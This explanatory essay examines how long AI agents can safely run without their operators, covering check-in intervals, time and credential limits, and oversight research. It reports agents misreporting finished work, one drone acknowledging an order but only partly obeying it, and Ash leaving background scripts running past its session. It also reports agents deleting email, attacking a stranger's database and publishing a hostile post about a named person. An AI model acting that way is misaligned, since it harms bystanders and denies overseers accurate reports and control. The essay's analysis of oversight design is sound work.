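The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates an absent operator needs. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success change by a fixed factor each time a task doubles in length. Extending it through Opus 4.6's two February horizons gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. The half-life formula, starting from the same 50% horizon, gives nearly 13 minutes. Neither number is reliable enough to plan around, but both curves imply that high reliability requires tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon. The half-life formula is probably too optimistic for a mixed workload.

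### What a success rate leaves out

A horizon measures the time a person would need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent working four times as fast as a person would finish a 10-hour task in two and a half hours. A failing agent may take much longer, because it can keep repeating steps without progress until its budget runs out. A 10-hour horizon therefore doesn't justify leaving an agent alone for 10 hours.

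Most failures also do no harm beyond the operator's lost time and money. An agent that can't fix a bug may report that it couldn't, or produce code that fails its tests. METR's success rates count these failures the same way as one that wipes a disk.

Harm can also come from tasks that succeed. Summer Yue's agent was good at deleting old email. Mythos 5 got its malicious package onto real machines, a necessary step in its plan. A test that checks only whether the agent reached its goal would pass an agent that harmed a stranger in the process.

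Suppose an agent harms somebody in one of every 1,000 tasks it fails and one of every 2,000 it completes successfully. At a 50% success rate, it causes harm in 7.5 of every 10,000 tasks. At 99%, it causes harm in about 5. Failures become fifty times rarer, but harm falls by only a third because successful tasks cause most of the remaining harm. These rates are invented, and the real ones must vary widely with what an agent can reach, but the example shows why a longer horizon may help the operator much more than bystanders.

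### Whether the operator can still correct it

A mid-course update is useful only if the launcher is still tracking the target. Likewise, an operator who checks in on an agent has to understand what it has been doing, which gets harder as the run gets longer. An agent that acted every ten seconds for 42 minutes would take about 250 actions, and an operator who spent 15 seconds on each would need more than an hour to review them.

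Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee AI agents. The developers set limits before assigning work, planned the task with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. Much of their effort therefore came before the agent started, when corrections are easiest to make.

The developers also took shortcuts. Some found the agent's code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is reasonable when the tests are good, but tests only check for problems their writer thought of. A test of a program's output would not normally detect that the agent had also uploaded a file to a public website. Some developers also relied on the agent's plan to predict what it would do. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect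 oversight.

The sample was only 17 developers, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most were experienced and used agents every day, so less expert users probably find oversight harder. The interviews relied on the developers' own accounts of how they work and didn't measure how many mistakes they caught.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current situation. Yet the operator has to take over when the machine fails, usually when the problem is hardest.

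Mitchell and colleagues see this happening to people who supervise agents. Repeated requests for approval wear down their attention. They lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on, because the agent produces more text than they can follow. Over months, they may lose the skill needed to recognise a mistake, and newcomers who learn a job with an agent may never acquire it. Companies also train models on people's feedback, so careless approval could make later models worse.

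The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment with the planted command supports the first step well, because testers refused less often as they saw more prompts. The case for a lasting loss of skill rests more on studies of other kinds of automation, studies of essay writing with chatbots, and self-reports. Some of the paper's evidence on coding agents comes from the interview study, and Passi is an author of both, so the two are not fully independent.

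The best counter-evidence is Anthropic's usage data, which show that experienced users interrupt agents more often. If experience mainly dulled people's judgement, they might be expected to interrupt less. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that an interruption shows only that the user was present. A developer may stop an agent because it is slow and still miss that it has misunderstood the job.

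Mitchell and colleagues criticise Anthropic's approach to oversight for relying on a well-trained agent to ask when it needs help, so that the operator doesn't have to follow everything. The agent then chooses when to bring the operator back and what to show. They argue that a human in the loop is useful only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

Better testing before release might also reduce the need for supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are built to handle situations nobody listed in advance, so no test can cover every sequence of actions. Yue's weeks of trouble-free use on a small inbox illustrate this limit. Testing can still remove many faults with little effort, and they do not argue against it.

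They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important moments and to build displays that help a returning user catch up. They also want employers to rotate supervisors and have them keep practicing the underlying work. Anthropic warns that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The two positions are fairly close, since the proposal calls for a few well-chosen pauses rather than a prompt before every command.

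Researchers could vary Anthropic's experiment to help settle how much the operator's understanding declines. They could plant a harmful action in the middle of a long run with no approval prompts, and record whether the operator notices it, how long that takes and whether the operator corrects it properly.

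## When an AI agent may continue alone and when it needs a check-in

An operator who may struggle to catch up with a long run has good reason to decide beforehand how far the agent should go without them. A missile's range and battery largely determine how far it goes without its operator, and an enemy may also affect this by jamming the datalink. Agents have rough equivalents of both the physical limits and the jamming.

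### Range: how long and how unfamiliar the task is

Many organisations seem to keep their agents to short tasks, the equivalent of a missile's short-range shot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened, and an operator can realistically read that many.

But length is a poor guide when a task is very different from anything the agent has done before. Summer Yue's real inbox differed from her test inbox mainly in size, and that was apparently enough to cause trouble. There is no standard unit for how much a real job differs from a test, but an operator can list what has changed, such as more data, a new tool, an unfamiliar website or recipients outside the company. If anything has changed, an early check-in makes sense even for a short task.

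Two agents with nearly the same average accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Perhaps one system gave better signs of which answers to doubt.

The need for checks also depends on how well a run is going. *Cadence* (2026) tested a program that inspected a coding agent's work every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. In runs that were going badly, the agent solved about 24% of its tasks when checked every 3 steps, but 14% when checked every 15. Runs that were going well succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, and checking them every 3 steps used 50% more tokens than checking every 15. The experiment shows when agents benefit from correction, but it doesn't show how often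 a person could provide it, because the inspector was a program that doesn't get tired.

The comparison with range has a more basic flaw, because a short task doesn't limit what an agent can harm the way range limits what a missile can hit. Two hours after submitting its code, the agent MJ Rathbun published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, which may have taken a single command. The harm an agent can do depends more on the accounts, machines and people it can reach than on the length of its task.

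### Battery: a limit somebody has to set

An agent on a server can keep running for as long as someone pays the bill, so someone has to set a time limit for it, as with a mine.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe agents that kept going for want of such a limit. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that ran around the clock on isolated virtual machines. One part of the study was a deliberate attempt to trap agents in a loop, and it took four tries:

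- A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes and stopped, as it should have.
- The researcher then asked Ash to write the time into a file and watch the same file for signs of going stale. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!"
- Ash was next supposed to compare notes with another agent, Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but sorted this out and ended the conversation after about six minutes.
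- Finally, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, adding a follow-up question each time. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

This is weak evidence that agents fall into loops on their own, because the researcher set out to cause one. These agents more often did the opposite and asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone, though faulty scheduling software may have contributed.

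Ash and Flux's conversation used under 7,000 tokens a day, so a cap of one million tokens would have let it continue for about five months. A time limit of one day would have stopped it much sooner. A time limit gives much less protection against an agent that spends money or sends messages quickly, so an operator also needs a cap on spending.

Neither limit would necessarily have stopped Ash's background scripts. They ran as ordinary programs on the owner's server, so they could keep running without the model after the session that started them had ended. An expiry limit has to cover any programs an agent leaves running as well as the agent itself.

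Expiring credentials are the closest equivalent to a missile's battery. Once a password or access key expires, the agent can't act through that account, whatever text the model produces. Microsoft's documentation describes a version of this for one of its agents, which must request temporary access on the user's behalf when it lacks a permission it needs, even in autonomous mode. This involves a person before the agent gains more access, although someone in a hurry may simply agree.

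Like a mine's timer, an expiry limit doesn't prevent harm before the deadline. An agent with one hour's access to a customer list could email everyone on it in the first minute. A limit can also take effect at a bad moment, such as halfway through moving a company's files. The missile's designers don't have to plan for an orderly stop, but an agent's operator should allow enough time and budget for the agent to reach a sensible stopping point.

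### Datalink: when the operator is silent

An agent usually can't tell whether its operator is asleep or has read its message and sees no need to reply. The operator therefore has to decide in advance whether an agent that gets no reply should pause, continue only with work that can be undone, or carry on as before.

Unlike a missile in flight, an AI agent can pause. If the agent is doing research overnight, a pause does little more than delay the work. But a pause can do damage if, say, the agent has taken a website offline for an update and then waits eight hours for an answer. A pause rule works best if the agent asks its questions before it starts something it can't safely leave half done.

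Some agent platforms suspend idle agents after 15 minutes by default. GenericAgent, developed by a joint laboratory of Fudan University and Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, can instead start working because the user is away. In one overnight session, it began after the user had been away for more than 30 minutes, with no instruction about what to do. A policy set beforehand allowed it to inspect the computer, write reports, create tools and do reversible local maintenance, but not to publish anything, make payments or make destructive changes to the system.

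In a session of at least 15 rounds, GenericAgent examined the computer's network ports, read technology websites and wrote scripts to monitor the machine. It also found two known security flaws in an installed software package and corrected inconsistent names among its own files. The developers chose this session from more than 500 to illustrate the agent's range of abilities, so it doesn't show how reliably the agent follows the policy.

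The policy is sensible because it rules out the actions that are hardest to fix if a correction comes late. But reversible work can still cause harm. The agent may reuse scripts it wrote overnight, so a mistake in one can affect the next day's work. Reading someone's medical records changes nothing on the disk, but the agent can't undo the breach of privacy. Someone or something also has to decide which actions count as reversible. If the model decides, it may be wrong, as Claude Mythos 5 was when it mistook real systems for simulated ones.

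*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a similar rule for military agents. An agent that misses a scheduled exchange with its operator may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. Sahoo also proposes an "irreversibility budget", under which every action has a score between 0 and 1. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause and ask for new authorisation. This would catch a series of small steps that each look acceptable but together commit the commander to something serious.

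In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25. The group limit matters because the individual budgets add up to 40. But a single drone could take five actions with the maximum score before it had to pause, so the budget can't replace approval for individual actions. Sahoo also wants agents to submit planned actions with their projected scores, which would help if the commander had time to read them. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works on a real system.

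Continuing alone makes most sense for work the operator has already approved in detail. The Pentagon's 2012 rule took this approach to jammed drones, which could attack targets an operator had selected but not choose new ones. Under the same rule, an agent could send ten emails its operator had read and approved but could not write an eleventh. A rule that allowed only reversible actions would block all ten because they can't be unsent, even though a person has already judged them. But approval can become outdated. If a deal falls through overnight, an email approved the previous afternoon may be wrong by morning.

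### Where the target is and what the operator wants

A mid-course update normally gives a missile the target's position, which its seeker can later measure. An update to an agent often concerns what the operator wants or permits, which the agent can't learn by examining the task more closely. Yue wanted her agent to suggest what to delete without deleting anything, and it could not have learned this by reading her inbox. A more capable model would understand the emails better but would still need her instruction. Anthropic's replays fit this too, since Claude Opus 4.7 stopped its attacks in response to a decision by the operator but not in response to a further fact about the target.

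Missiles and agents differ here in degree, because an update can also redirect some missiles to a new target. But a missile flies for minutes towards something the pilot has already chosen, so the pilot has little time to change their mind. An agent may work for days from one sentence of instructions, and the operator may realize some of what they want only when they see a draft they dislike.

An agent that can read old emails and earlier corrections may learn to guess what its operator wants, as a good human assistant often does. This could remove many check-ins about tone, format or which meetings matter. It helps less when the agent needs permission, because an operator who would probably agree to a payment has not yet agreed to it. Some actions also need permission from someone other than the operator. Anthropic's testers, for example, could not have authorised Opus 4.7 to enter a stranger's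 database.

Sahoo lists misread instructions as one failure that older military automation did not have, since a drone that follows fixed waypoints has nothing to interpret. Another is when an agent accepts a correction and then plans around it. In Sahoo's scenario, a commander tells the drones to disregard a false target, and one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from that target.

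An acknowledgement is therefore not enough to show that a check-in has worked. Shapira and colleagues documented several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed they had not. Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewing an agent's output does not reliably catch its mistakes. The operator needs to check what the agent has changed, and check again after correcting it.

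Unlike a missile, an agent also chooses intermediate goals. During their nine-day conversation, Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating agents, a larger project than the message exchange they had been told to keep up. An operator who approves the final goal has not necessarily approved every step the agent chooses along the way, so a check-in should cover the next steps as well as the work so far.

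*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale with three levels of autonomy. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives people set, one at the middle level adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the highest level develops its own objectives. The paper argues that no AI should operate at the highest level without responsible human oversight. GenericAgent's overnight session appears to reach that level, since the agent chose its own tasks. But people had fixed what it was allowed to do, and those limits probably matter more to a bystander than who chose the task.

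An agent is easier to make safe than a missile in one respect, because its operator can often end the program, cancel its credentials and restore files from a backup. Operators of most missiles have no similar options after launch. But stopping an agent helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, which depends on how often they check.

### How often to check

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers have long modelled how often to inspect railway tracks, drains and factories. A simple version of this reasoning works for AI agents.

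Let *c* be the cost of one check-in, *r* the number of times per hour that the agent goes wrong, and *d* the damage it does in each hour until someone notices. If the operator checks every *T* hours, the checks cost *c*/*T* per hour. A fault starts, on average, halfway between two checks, so it lasts *T*/2 hours and costs *dT*/2. The average hourly cost is:

cost = c/T + rdT/2

Checking less often saves on checks but lets faults last longer. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval:

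T = √(2c/(rd))

Suppose a check-in takes $20 of the operator's time and the agent goes wrong once in 100 hours, so *r* is 0.01.

| Damage per hour until noticed | Best interval | Average hourly cost of checks and damage |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 10 hours | $4 |
| $400 | 3.2 hours | $13 |
| $4,000 | 1 hour | $40 |
| $40,000 | 19 minutes | $126 |

Under this formula, a check-in interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total loss by only 25%, so an operator can misjudge the damage by a factor of four and still choose a reasonably good interval.

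It also helps an operator decide whether an agent can work overnight. If the agent could do $400 of damage an hour, checking it every eight hours instead of on the best schedule raises the average cost from about $13 an hour to $18.50, which many operators would accept. If it could do $40,000 of damage an hour, the cost rises from $126 to about $1,600, and even the best schedule is too expensive if the agent's work is worth only $50 an hour. The operator would do better to give the agent a copy of the data or fewer permissions, since reducing the possible damage a hundredfold lets it work alone ten times as long.

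How long an agent may continue alone depends on whose losses the operator counts. If strangers bear 99% of a $40,000 loss, an operator who considers only their own losses counts $400 and checks every 3.2 hours instead of every 19 minutes. That schedule may be rational for the operator but leave bystanders badly protected.

The model also assumes that every check finds any fault present. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents through 40 tasks, and in five of those tasks the person missed an error. If a check finds a fault only half the time, the fault lasts three times as long on average, and the best interval in the $400 case falls from 3.2 hours to about 1.8. But checking more often can make people less attentive, as Anthropic's experiment with the planted command suggests, so an operator can't keep shortening the interval and expect the same quality of review.

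The constant failure rate, which the half-life model of agents' success rates also assumes, is another simplification, because errors seem to come in clusters. For example, a coding agent that misreads one test may edit the wrong file and then base its next step on the result. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that taking earlier errors into account improved predictions of agents' errors in two sets of recorded runs. They call the analysis exploratory, and people had only provisionally labelled the errors in one of the sets.

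If errors do cluster, an operator who finds one should check again soon. If an error temporarily makes further errors 16 times as likely, the best interval between checks falls to a quarter of its usual length, from 3.2 hours to about 47 minutes in the $400 case. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees each error promptly, and they note that delays could let errors build up before anyone takes over. An operator's absence would cause such a delay.

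### Acts that need approval first

The interval between check-ins matters only when damage grows with time. Some mistakes do all their damage at once, such as making a payment that the bank won't reverse or posting a secret publicly. A later check on these costs money and repairs nothing, so the agent needs approval before it acts.

A check-in is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. If a request takes $2 of the operator's attention and the action has a 1% chance of being wrong, an operator who catches every mistake should be asked whenever a mistake would cost more than $200. If the operator refuses only 13.6% of bad requests, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the threshold rises to about $1,470. A few requests that operators read carefully may therefore prevent more losses than many that they approve with little attention.

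Assigning a value to the damage makes little sense for some acts, such as publishing an accusation about a named person. The operator can't easily estimate the harm and has no right to trade it against their own time. A fixed list of acts that always need approval is simpler. In another GenericAgent session, a user asked the agent to order two cups of milk tea by phone but to stop at the payment page. The agent chose the drinks, filled the basket and stopped as asked.

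### What researchers and lawyers propose

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a project with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report says that people can't approve every action in a long run. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

It also recommends that developers put the controls for stopping an agent outside the model's own reasoning, where the agent can't interfere with them. Operators should be able to slow, pause, redirect or isolate an agent without always having to end the whole job. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in should be responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary.

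Under the companion report's idea of "graduated autonomy", operators loosen approval requirements for an agent that has performed reliably. This is reasonable as long as the agent's record comes from similar work, which was not true of Yue's agent. An operator who relaxes the rules for one job should probably restore them when the data, tools or recipients change.

The companion report leaves the safe retirement of agents to future work, including how to cancel their credentials and end their background tasks. Ash's scripts created this problem. The report also does not cover agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals.

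Legal scholars have focused on whether existing law requires any of this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, override their output and halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this suits agents. Someone must specify in advance which events should trigger an automatic kill switch, but agents often work in situations nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has acted on the outside world.

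Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the duties of the company that builds a system and those of the company that uses it. The provider must design oversight measures and explain them. The user must monitor the system, suspend it if certain risks arise and assign competent people to oversee it, but the Act does not clearly oblige the user to carry out the provider's measures. Many agents don't count as high-risk, so these duties don't apply to them. For those that do, the EU has delayed the obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The researchers conclude that lawmakers will need to change course soon, and that regulators lack suitable tools to monitor agents in use and intervene.

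### Do check-ins defeat the purpose?

People use agents so that they don't have to do or watch the work. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that oversight is expensive and can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work by itself. A participant in the first study by Zhou and colleagues said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

But seven of the eight participants in that study also disliked checking only at the end. When the result was wrong, they had to search the whole history for the first mistake, correct it and wait while the agent redid everything after it. Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model that schedules check-ins to minimise the total time. Checking earlier is more useful when steps are more likely to fail or take longer to redo.

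They then asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. People finished 13.54% sooner on average with check-ins during the task than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred the check-ins. So check-ins can save the operator time as well as prevent harm.

The saving came from catching errors early, and the researchers had built errors into the simulation. With a more reliable agent, people would have fewer errors to catch, and the same check-ins might slow them down. The tasks also had fairly clear right answers and did not affect outsiders. For an agent that rarely fails and works on a copy of the data, the objection is largely right, and one review at the end may be enough.

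It is also right about work in which nearly every step is irreversible. An agent that negotiates with strangers by email all day might need approval for every message. The agent would save its operator the typing, but the operator would still have to read and think about each reply.
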